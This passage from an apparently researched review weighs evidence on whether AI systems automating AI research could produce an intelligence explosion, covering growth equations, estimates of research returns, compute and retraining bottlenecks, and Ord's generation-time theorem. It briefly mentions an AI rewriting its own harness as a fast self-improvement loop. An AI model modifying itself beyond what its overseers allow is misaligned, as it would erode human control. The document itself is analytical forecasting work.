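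A developer can deal with forgotten rules by having the agent reread them, which is easier than changing the weights. In the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, the harness put nearly all the instructions in one file, which the agent read at every turn. The agent still ran experiments that were too small and managed its budget badly, so forgetting the instructions was not the only problem.

Each time the bug in the first harness occurred, the agent lost its accumulated context and had to start again from its files. This happened 14 times to the alarm agent and five times to the personality agent. If lost context were the main problem, the alarm agent should have done much worse, although two runs are too few to settle the question. The alarm agent scored 1 and the personality agent scored 2, but Kirgis and colleagues saw no difference in the quality of the papers or in the kinds of mistakes.

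The strongest evidence for poor judgement is that the agents often had the information they needed. The AI reviews of their work noted that the examples were hand-picked and the conclusions went too far. Human reviewers considered these faults fatal, but the AI reviews listed them among many small complaints, and the agents gave them all similar weight. A better memory would have preserved the criticism, but it would not have helped the agents judge which parts mattered.

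A defender of continual learning could reply that researchers learn this judgement on the job. If so, judgement and continual learning are not really rival explanations, and the question is whether a model can learn this judgement in training, before it starts work. Kirgis and colleagues suggest teaching it by using AI reviews as the score in reinforcement learning. But they acknowledge that both of their papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

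Some evidence suggests that notes can't replace practice. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by Epoch AI in which leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8, played a complex board game 30 times and did not improve, even though they could write down what they had learned. This is a better test of learning on the job than a single research project, and the result supports the case made by critics of fixed weights. It conflicts with the success of written memories in *Learning on the Job*, perhaps because only some tasks yield lessons that fit into a short rule. But none of the models in the board game experiment could change its weights, so we don't know whether that would have helped.

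Retraining has clearly helped. The best Claude score on PostTrainBench rose from 9.9 percent to 17.1 and then 23.2 across three models released within about six months, all of which had fixed weights during use. Higher scores on a test of post-training may be weak evidence of better judgement, since the test supplies the goal. Still, anyone who saw the first model fail could easily have blamed its fixed weights, even though later models with the same limitation scored higher.

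It is also unclear how much good judgement AI research needs. Anthropic argues that new ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are already good at that. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended questions like theirs.

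Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations better than any of these studies do by giving agents a series of ten related projects. Some agents would keep only notes between projects, while others would also update their weights, and the researchers would then compare the last few papers from each group. If the agents with changing weights did much better, that would be strong evidence that continual learning matters. If both groups kept making the same mistakes, the cause would probably be how the models choose what to do. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers, but single projects can't show whether agents improve over a series.

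## Whether each generation gains more or less than the last

Even if AI systems help build every new model, progress could still slow down, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The most serious sceptics accept that AI will do a growing share of AI research, but they doubt that the gains will compound.

### Lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert agrees that models have become central to building new models. He expects them to take over much of the engineering, then routine research such as choosing settings and running small experiments. But he thinks progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight, because the process loses some efficiency at each step. As a company applies more agents and computing power to a problem, the agents increasingly repeat each other's work.

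One reason is that agents are good at *narrow* research. They can lower a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but lower error doesn't always make a model more useful to people. According to Lambert, the best researchers make many ideas work together. He says that over 90 percent of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, which developers have to gain without making the model worse at other things. He also recalls that when he was a doctoral student, people were excited about AutoML, a field that tried to automate the choice of architectures and settings, but it never changed his job.

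Chan and colleagues are more hopeful because agents can quickly test whether a change speeds up their own progress. Such tests don't help much with choosing which project to pursue, and the two rejected NeurIPS papers suggest that Lambert was right about the agents of mid-2026. His claim that models will level off at research because the goal is too broad is harder to judge. Models' scores on research benchmarks have kept rising, but those benchmarks are narrow too.

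Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. A researcher who used to write code by hand gains a great deal from directing three or four agents. Some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few could come up with 300 useful tasks a day. He expects AI managers to have the same problem, partly because similar models tend to produce similar solutions.

A company could also use its gains to run each copy faster or to build a model with better ideas, rather than to run more copies. Lambert doubts that such a model will come soon.

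Lastly, people decide who gets a company's computing power. Lambert thinks they are unlikely to set aside billions of dollars' worth for AI systems to experiment with on their own. He considers this a minor obstacle, and a company can remove it whenever it decides its AI would spend the money better.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) disputes the more ambitious claim that self-improving machines will keep accelerating until they are far more intelligent than any human, perhaps hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent. He thinks this claim needs exceptionally strong evidence, because rapid growth usually levels off. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated world population growth to infinity by 2026, but growth has since slowed.

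This is a reasonable standard for the claim he attacks. Chan and colleagues make a smaller claim, that AI could compress years of progress into months. Such a burst could leave people struggling to keep up even if it leveled off long before AI became a thousand times as intelligent as a person.

Thorstad's best-supported objection is that ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the research behind this became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research can't escape the problem, because it comes from the subject rather than the researcher.

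Believers in an intelligence explosion mostly accept that research problems get harder, but they argue that better AI could enlarge the research workforce faster than the difficulty grows. The history of chips gives this argument some support. Eth and Davidson cite estimates that the cost of computing has halved about seven times for each doubling of total research spending, or about five times for the graphics chips used in AI, though both figures may be too high. Chip research became much less productive, but its results still grew faster than the effort put into it.

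Thorstad also warns about *bottlenecks*. By Amdahl's law, automating nine tenths of a process speeds it up at most tenfold. A tenfold speedup of AI research would still be enormous, so this objection is stronger against unlimited acceleration than against a dangerous burst. The same is true of the objection that progress will run into *physical limits*. Such limits exist, but Eth and Davidson see no reason why they should lie just above human ability. They expect the first fully automated AI researchers to need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests plenty of room for improvement.

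Finally, Thorstad argues that *intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it*. Exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in chess ratings, protein folding and weather forecasting. Chess ratings understate the gains, because every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds by about ten. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and METR published one the following year. Its time horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. But computing power was growing exponentially too, and a task that takes a person twice as long doesn't necessarily require twice the intelligence.

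### The growth equation

Economists have a standard equation for the contest between a growing research workforce and ideas that get harder to find:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much useful work a given amount of computing power can do, and dA/dt is how fast that efficiency improves. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the scale.

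The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for one another. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a team of fixed size could improve the software by the same percentage every year. The higher β is, the faster that percentage shrinks as the software gets better.

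While people do the research, L grows only when companies hire. Suppose that AI takes over all the research and runs on a fixed amount of computing power, C. The labour is then the computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software:

L = C·A

Putting this into the first equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate of the software:

(1/A) dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Since C is fixed, everything depends on the last exponent. If λ is larger than β, better software makes the growth rate rise. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Researchers usually write this condition as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

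r = λ/β

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady percentage rate if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1. If new generations arrived at regular intervals, an r above 1 would make each generation's percentage gain larger than the last.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. The chips can run one researcher at first. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two. Each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one version of the example, and one and a half times as many in the other. With λ equal to 1, r is about 0.63 in the first version and 1.71 in the second.

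| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed, r ≈ 0.63 | Months taken | Papers needed, r ≈ 1.71 | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both versions. In the first, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, and progress tapers off. In the second, the workforce grows faster, and the doublings come so quickly that the formula reaches infinity after eight months, which no real process can do. As software approaches the best that a given set of chips can run, r has to fall below 1, but nobody knows how far away that point is.

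Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and software efficiency doubles in the first month after full automation. Each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but the software still becomes about 30 times as efficient within a year.

The equation also gives one way to make Lambert's prediction precise. If λ is 1, A grows in a straight line when r is 0.5, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. But Lambert doesn't say what he would measure, and A could grow exponentially while the software's usefulness to customers grew much more slowly.

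Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses r instead for the exponent 1 + λ − β. With fixed computing power, the speed of improvement is proportional to A raised to this exponent. Both versions of r have their threshold at 1, but they can differ a lot elsewhere. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.3. From here on, r means the ratio.

### Estimates of r

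Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human effort behind it has grown. For example, Eth and Davidson cite a study of computing in general, in which the typical type of algorithm became 28 percent more efficient a year on large problems. They put the growth of the programming workforce at about 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, though they advise taking it "with an especially large grain of salt".

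The most prominent estimates for AI come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), with central values from about 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents them alongside several others and adds a new one.

| What improved | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
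| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, separate estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI models, mainly the cost of running them (Tadepalli's estimate) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1, which rules out gains that shrink with each generation. Nobody has a direct measure of research effort, which weakens all the estimates. Ho and Whitfill count the people who have published papers in a field. This leaves out researchers in neighbouring fields whose ideas the field borrowed, and counts a famous scientist and a first-year student equally.

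Chan and colleagues use these figures to work out how fast progress could accelerate. They average the three areas, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The growth rate of the software then rises with A^0.39, so each doubling of A makes growth 2^0.39 ≈ 1.31 times as fast, and the next doubling takes only 76 percent as long. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for the efficiency of training. It takes between eight and nine doublings for the pace to increase tenfold. Nine take

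4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

At that point, AI would make a year of today's progress in about five weeks. The software would also be about 500 times as efficient as at the start.

The calculation assumes that AI has fully automated the research, that r stays the same through all nine doublings, and that computing power, data and the length of training runs don't slow progress. Even under these assumptions, the result depends heavily on numbers that researchers know only roughly. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because researchers often duplicate each other's work. Tadepalli's model doesn't allow λ to exceed 1. If r stayed the same, the tenfold increase would take about 23 months with a λ of 1 and nearly four years with a λ of 0.5. The starting pace matters just as much. Tadepalli's own estimate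 of efficiency growth implies a doubling time of nine months, which would lengthen the 17 months to almost three years.

The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace. Full automation might speed up progress by adding the equivalent of millions of researchers, and Eth and Davidson guess that the doubling time might fall to a month or two straight away.

A more basic problem is that the estimates of r come from years when computing power was growing very fast, so some of what looks like better software may be the effect of bigger computers. The Transformer, for example, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones, so its measured benefit grew as companies bought more chips, even without new ideas. Tadepalli cites a study that retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. It accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between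 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only 2.6 for everything else.

A company with a large but fixed supply of chips wouldn't be limited to that last 2.6-fold gain, because it could still discover designs that work well at its scale. But it would lose the benefit of old ideas becoming more valuable as computing power grows. Chan and colleagues accept that this loss could make the true r lower than the historical estimates. However, most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and harnesses, which could make the true r higher. Eth and Davidson's best guess for r, including such improvements and gains in capability, was 1 to 4. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 to account for fixed hardware, a range that includes both a fizzle and an explosion.

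### Whether experiments need more computing power

The equation includes only labour as an input to research, but researchers also need chips to run experiments. If AI multiplies the labour and the supply of chips stays the same, experiments may limit how fast research advances. How much they limit it depends on how easily careful thought can replace an experiment.

Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*. When it is zero, two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers, so a firm with ten taxis gains nothing from an eleventh driver. When it is above 1, a firm can largely make up for a shortage of one input by using more of the other. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity between computing power and labour in AI research using two reasonable methods. Tadepalli reports that they found 2.58 when they counted all the computing power used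 for research, and about zero when they counted experiments as large as the leading training runs.

The second result would prevent a software intelligence explosion. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also increase the effective size of the leading models. Suppose an experiment is useful only if it is at least a tenth the size of the main training run. A company that doubles its training efficiency can run twice as many experiments of the old size. But if it also uses the gain to double the effective size of its main run, the smallest useful experiment doubles in size too, and the company can run no more useful experiments than before.

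The online essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a less extreme case. A common formula for combining the two inputs is

pace = (½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ (rho) is negative if neither input can fully replace the other. Set today's labour, computing power and pace all to 1, and let ρ be −0.2. As labour grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero, and the pace approaches (½)^(−5) = 32. So even an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could speed up progress only about thirtyfold. That rules out an endless explosion, but it leaves room for the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe.

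It is unclear how large experiments have to be. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, and Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to get better at such extrapolation. They might also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, or concentrate on prompts and harnesses, which take little computing power to test. But Lambert's point about narrow measures applies here. Developers can predict a large model's error rate quite well from small models, but they also need to know whether people will find it useful and whether it will be better at research.

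Ho and Whitfill think the debate rests on less reliable data than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to get better data. A company could give comparable teams different amounts of computing power for the same research problem and compare their progress. If the teams with little computing power and plenty of AI labour kept up, the case that computing power is a bottleneck would be much weaker.

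### Where the data would come from

Data is a different kind of limit because it could hold back some abilities much more than others. People can write examples for a model that is worse than they are, but they may struggle to show a superhuman model how to improve. Practice with automatic scoring avoids this problem in mathematics and coding. Chan and colleagues think it may also work in AI research, but less easily in fields such as biology. A shortage of data could therefore limit what new models can do in other fields without necessarily stopping recursive self-improvement.

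### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

AI companies have not yet reached full automation, though it is a convenient assumption. Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, instead examines what happens while AI takes over tasks one by one. He objects that in the standard equation, having more researchers can make up for having less capable ones. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

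Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. *Capability*, written α (alpha), is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much work AI does with a given amount of computing power on the tasks it can already do. If AI gets better at a task it could already do, he counts this as efficiency.

If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly and then waits for people. The most research that a human workforce L could then support is

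L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is zero, progress on one task can't make up for delays on another, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with its tenfold limit when AI does 90 percent of the tasks. But Tadepalli's main estimate of σ is 0.61, and with that value the limit is about 370-fold. A lot therefore depends on a number that, as he acknowledges, nobody has measured for AI research. He takes it from a model of the wider economy.

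If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, so each task gets less computing power. An explosion needs both kinds of progress. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, and both have to be above 1:

r_E = g_ν ÷ g_R

r_C = g_α ÷ ((1 − σ) g_R)

Here g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency, g_α is the rate of decline in the share of tasks that only people can do, and g_R is the growth rate of research effort. AI has recently become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. This gives r_E = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07, just above the threshold.

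Capability is harder to measure, because no one has published a full list of the tasks in AI research. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it publishes only the totals. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones, and estimates how working hours are spread across tasks of different lengths. On his main estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46 percent of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. These estimates give an r_C of 3.45, well above 1.

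He then repeated the calculation 200,000 times with different values for the uncertain numbers. Efficiency passed the threshold in 56 percent of cases, capability in 85 percent, and both did in 49 percent. Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent is how often an intelligence explosion occurs in his model when the inputs vary across the published evidence, not the probability of one. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is usually the weaker of the two, as it was in 80 percent of cases. Better data on efficiency alone would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, because existing estimates of efficiency differ more than tenfold.

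The capability result may be less secure than it looks. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, so a rising horizon is weak evidence of progress on the messy work of combining many ideas that Lambert describes. The estimated distribution of working hours relies on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. If Tadepalli includes tasks longer than one hour, the figure describing this distribution falls from 1.31 to 0.52. This change alone would leave r_C above 1, but if σ were also zero, r_C would be only about 0.5, and human tasks would limit progress.

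Tadepalli's model also omits factors that could make an explosion more or less likely. It doesn't include the computing power needed for experiments, which may be the largest obstacle. It never reaches full automation, and it doesn't separately account for AI that is better than any human at choosing what to research. In a 2026 paper that Chan and colleagues cite, Tom Davidson and colleagues studied AI that speeds up research on both software and chips. They found that explosive growth is possible in principle even if some tasks stay hard to automate, as long as automation of the others advances fast enough. But nobody has good evidence about which tasks would stay hard to automate.

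### Whether progress has already accelerated

If AI has started to speed up its own development, recent progress should show signs of it. According to Chan and colleagues, METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Models' capabilities have therefore improved faster, but AI's contributions to research may not be the cause. Staff at the leading companies more than doubled each year, and the computing power used for the largest training runs grew about 4.5-fold a year. Companies also learned to train models to reason at length before answering, which could raise the time horizon whether or not AI did any of the research.

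In *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and colleagues count a loop as self-sustaining only if progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips. This is a stricter test than whether AI makes researchers more productive, which it clearly can, because a company could double its productivity and stay at that rate without ever entering an explosion. Chan and colleagues rely on this analysis when they judge that the gains from AI are still too small for an explosion, though they add that newer systems are probably getting close.

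Existing measurements are too imprecise to detect a modest effect. If software was doubling in efficiency every 4.5 months, a 20 percent speedup, the top of Amodei's guess for Anthropic, would shorten that to 3.75 months. But one of the main studies of training efficiency could only narrow the doubling time to between 4.5 and 14.3 months, a range much wider than the change the speedup would make.

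Chan and colleagues say a better estimate of r requires figures on how AI companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. The companies have these figures, but outsiders mostly can't see them. Without them, even the start of an explosion might be hard to recognise. On Chan and colleagues' central estimates, the first three doublings after full automation would take about 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months, so more than ten months would pass before the pace had clearly doubled.

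## How long a generation takes and how that limits the speed

In the growth equation, every improvement in AI software takes effect as soon as somebody finds it. Some improvements do work like that, such as a way to run an existing model with less compute. But a better training algorithm speeds up research only after the company has trained a new model with it and put that model to work.

Models with fixed weights have to wait for a new training run in every generation, while a system that learned continually could absorb at least some improvements without stopping. A long enough wait would slow the loop however good the models were at research. Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most significant of the slow processes that could delay an intelligence explosion, but say there is no direct evidence of how long the delay would be. The indirect evidence consists of data on past training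 runs and a few simple mathematical models.

### How long training runs last

A training run for a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, who cite Epoch AI. Epoch studied 38 language models published since 2020, each among the five largest of its time by training computation. Training time for these models grew about 1.4-fold a year. Longer runs allow more computation without more chips, and they account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018.

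Runs probably can't keep getting longer. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, point out that a run that starts later can use better chips and better algorithms, so it will eventually overtake one that started too early. In its simplest form, the calculation supposes that a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date and starts training L years before. The amount of computation grows in proportion to L. But an earlier start means older technology, which makes each chip less effective by a factor of e^(−gL), where g is the yearly rate at which chips and algorithms improve. The company should therefore choose the L that maximises

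L e^(−gL),

and this is L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that chips give 1.35 times as much computing for the money. So

g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40

and the longest sensible run is 1 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This agrees with Epoch AI's own central estimate, which has a range of about 6 to 14 months. The 2022 estimate was 14 to 15 months.

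On current trends, training runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with an uncertainty range of August 2025 to September 2029. Extrapolating the same trend gives about seven months for the longest runs of October 2026, but AI companies seldom say how long they train their models.

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* tested the theory on data from past runs and found no support for it. Companies may choose the length of a run for other reasons, such as a launch date. The theory is still useful here because it connects the length of a run to the pace of progress. If AI researchers doubled the efficiency of algorithms every month, g would be about 8.6, and the longest sensible run would last six weeks. A company would then have a strong reason to shorten its runs, even though runs have been getting longer so far.

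### Release dates and generations

A company can release models more often than it completes the loop, so you can't work out how long a generation takes from public release dates alone. Suppose a company starts a three-month training run on the first day of every month. It will soon be finishing a new model every month. But the model finished at the end of May began training at the start of March, so only models finished by the end of February could have helped design it. Each generation therefore takes at least three months, plus the time the finished model needs to find improvements for the next run.

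Some releases are also the same pre-trained network with new post-training. They take less time to make, but they may bring a smaller improvement.

Release dates can also make the loop look slower than it is, because a company can use a model for its own research before selling it. According to the forum discussion *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024 and o3 on 20 December 2024, 99 days apart. It released them on 5 December 2024 and 16 April 2025, 132 days apart.

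A generation lasts from the day a model starts doing research to the day its successor takes over. By Amdahl's law, speeding up only some steps in this cycle is limited by the time the other steps take. Suppose research takes nine months and training takes three. If AI makes research ten times faster, a generation shrinks from 12 months to 3.9, so the loop runs only about three times as fast. Even if research were instant, a generation would still take three months because of training.

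### Davidson's estimates of the delay

Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), presented as a rough research note for Forethought, estimates how much retraining would slow a software intelligence explosion. Davidson measures acceleration by how many times software efficiency must double before the pace of progress doubles. Ignoring retraining, he estimates about five doublings, but the number could be as low as two or above ten.

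With retraining, each generation has a research step and a training step, and both must take half as long for the whole cycle to take half as long. Five doublings of efficiency halve the research step. To halve the training step, the company uses a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computation, rather than to train a better one. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five. Acceleration takes about 20 percent longer, but retraining does not prevent an explosion that would otherwise have happened.

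This result depends on how well companies can divide training among many chips. Each update to the weights has to wait for the one before, and if these waits determine how long training takes, halving the computation won't halve the time. Davidson says that retraining could then slow an intelligence explosion much more.

The extra doubling also matters more when acceleration is fast. If one doubling of efficiency would otherwise have been enough to double the pace, two are now needed. On Chan and colleagues' central estimates, the growth rate rises with A^0.39, so the pace doubles after 1 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 2.6 doublings of efficiency. Davidson's correction would raise that to 3.6, and the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues expect in 17 months would take about 23.

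Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model in which the delays are much longer. It begins when a company has just finished a 100-day run and has an AI that can do all AI research. Software efficiency is then doubling about once a month, roughly ten times the pace of early 2025. In one version, the company uses all its training chips for research, and every discovery takes effect at once. In the other, half the chips do research while the other half keep training the AI with the latest algorithms. The table shows how long each version takes to reach infinity, which only marks the end of the explosion.

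| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace (N) | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, first run 100 days | Months with retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

When N is 3 and the first run lasts 100 days, the explosion takes 16 months instead of 5. It starts slowly because the original training still makes up most of what the model has learned. After 60 days, each unit of computation trains the model four times as effectively as it did at first, but the model's total effective training has grown only 1.6-fold. It has grown 2.5-fold after 100 days and 13-fold after 200. (Davidson's text gives a hundredfold gain by day 200, which doesn't match his table, so these figures are rough.) Some of the delay comes from research getting only half of the chips, rather than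 from waiting.

The two methods give such different answers because they assume different training times when AI fully automates research. In the theoretical argument, companies shorten their training runs as AI gradually takes over research, so runs are already short by the time progress is ten times as fast. In the spreadsheet, full automation arrives while runs still last 100 days. When Davidson reduces the first run to 30 days, an explosion with N at 3 takes 10 months, which is twice as long as without retraining, rather than three times as long. Retraining therefore slows progress more if automation arrives suddenly.

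So far, AI has taken over research gradually, as the theoretical argument assumes, but training runs have been getting longer. If companies follow the logic of the longest training run, runs should get shorter as progress speeds up. At the spreadsheet's starting pace, that logic implies runs of about six weeks, between Davidson's two starting points. Overall, he concludes that an explosion probably won't finish within ten months unless training runs have already shrunk to a month or less, or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large.

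The spreadsheet also assumes that the company keeps training the same model. Ege Erdil has made a version in which every new model starts from scratch, but Davidson doesn't give its results. Starting from scratch wouldn't necessarily be slower. The company loses the original 100 days of training, but the whole new run uses better algorithms. Once algorithms are four times as efficient, the same chips could match the original model in 25 days. But a discovery made the day after a run begins may have to wait for the next run. A company that wants to change the network's architecture may have to start from scratch anyway.

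### What a minimum generation time would rule out

Ord asks whether growth that happens in separate steps can become infinite. He compares AI development to a microphone near a loudspeaker. The microphone picks up the loudspeaker's sound, the loudspeaker plays it back louder, and the louder sound travels back to the microphone. If the two are 30 metres apart, each step takes about a tenth of a second, which is short enough that an equation for smooth growth describes the result well enough. The steps in AI development can take months or years, so a smooth equation may be badly wrong.

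Let Aₙ be the ability of the AI after *n* generations, ΔAₙ = Aₙ₊₁ − Aₙ the gain from one generation to the next, and Tₙ the time that generation *n* takes. Ord proves that ability reaches infinity by some finite date if and only if

∑ Tₙ converges and ∑ ΔAₙ diverges to +∞.

The condition on Tₙ requires generations to get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period. Ord calls it the *Zeno condition*, after the Greek philosopher known for his paradoxes about infinitely many steps. The condition on ΔAₙ, which he calls the *boundlessness condition*, requires the gains to add up to more than any fixed amount.

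A finite number of generations, each with a finite gain, can produce only a finite ability. But if infinitely many generations fit into a finite period and their gains have no upper bound, ability passes every level before the period ends.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. Suppose generation *n* takes 1/n years. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so ability never becomes infinite by a fixed date, even if each generation multiplies it by a huge number. If generation *n* takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, the sum is finite, and ability becomes infinite by a fixed date even if generation *n* adds only 1/n to it.

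The Zeno condition fails if there is any minimum generation time. If each generation takes at least a month, there can be at most 12 in a year, so ability after a year is finite however large the gain from each one.

Growth can still be extremely fast. Suppose ability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of the current ability. Over the next five generations, it rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. If each generation takes three months, that is a three-millionfold increase in 15 months. The corresponding smooth equation reaches infinity after three months, when the stepped version has only reached 2, so the steps delay growth a great deal but still allow a fast takeoff.

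This example also shows why doubling times are a poor substitute for generation times. Ord defines the doubling time as the length of a generation divided by the number of times ability doubles during it. In the last generation of the example, ability doubles about every eight days, but the generation still takes three months. Someone who saw only the doubling times might wrongly conclude that the loop was speeding up.

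Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. He describes a plausible course for an explosion if each generation improves ability by the same proportion:

- While people do the research, ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- As AI takes over, generations get shorter and the growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
- Once generations can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
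- Finally, ability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

Growth returns to a steady exponential only if each generation brings the same proportional gain. If r stayed above 1, progress could keep accelerating even at the minimum generation time.

Ord's theorem is about infinity, which nobody expects AI to reach. It doesn't settle how short a generation can get or how much each one adds, which are what matter in practice. Ord says that progress could become dangerous if AI research went ten times as fast, even if the shape of the curve stayed the same.

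### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up to illustrate Ord's result and are not a forecast. Suppose that ability doubles in every generation. The first generation takes three months, and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before:

Tₙ = 3 × 0.9^(n−1) months

With no minimum, the total time for infinitely many generations is

3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30 months.

Ability would therefore become infinite after two and a half years.

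Now suppose that no generation can take less than one month. The eleventh generation takes 1.05 months, and the twelfth would take 0.94, so this is where the minimum takes effect. By then, the time that has passed is

30 × (1 − 0.9¹¹) ≈ 21 months,

and ability has grown 2¹¹ = 2,048-fold. From then on, it doubles 12 times a year, compared with a rate of 4 times a year at the start.

| Months since the start | Doublings if every generation takes 3 months | Doublings if generations shorten, with no minimum | Doublings if generations shorten to a minimum of 1 month |
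|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 24 | 8 | 15 | 14 |
| 30 | 10 | infinitely many | 20 |
| 36 | 12 | – | 26 |

With a minimum generation time, ability increases a millionfold in 30 months instead of becoming infinite. That is still about a thousand times what the company would have reached if every generation had taken three months.

After a year, all three cases have the same number of completed generations. Timing each generation would show the difference sooner than counting them, because the fourth takes 2.2 months if generations are getting shorter.

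The example also leaves out the research needed to keep up this pace. If doubling ability requires doubling effective training, and the number of chips stays the same, software efficiency has to double every month once each generation takes a month. That is a 4,096-fold gain each year, compared with the 3-fold gain that Epoch AI estimates for algorithms now. The company might well run out of good ideas long before the length of training runs became the main limit.

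### Ways around full retraining

A company can benefit from some discoveries without training a whole new network. Ord points out that self-improvement can involve many loops running at once at very different speeds. A new technology for making chips takes decades, a better method of pre-training takes months, and an AI can rewrite its own harness in seconds.

One shortcut is to improve the same network repeatedly through post-training and changes to its harness. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), by Davidson, Denain and colleagues, gives an early estimate of how much this helps. They reviewed methods such as teaching a model to use tools, giving it better prompts, and having it write several answers and pick the best. They estimated that matching the improvement from most of these methods would have taken more than 5 times as much training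 computation, and for some, more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

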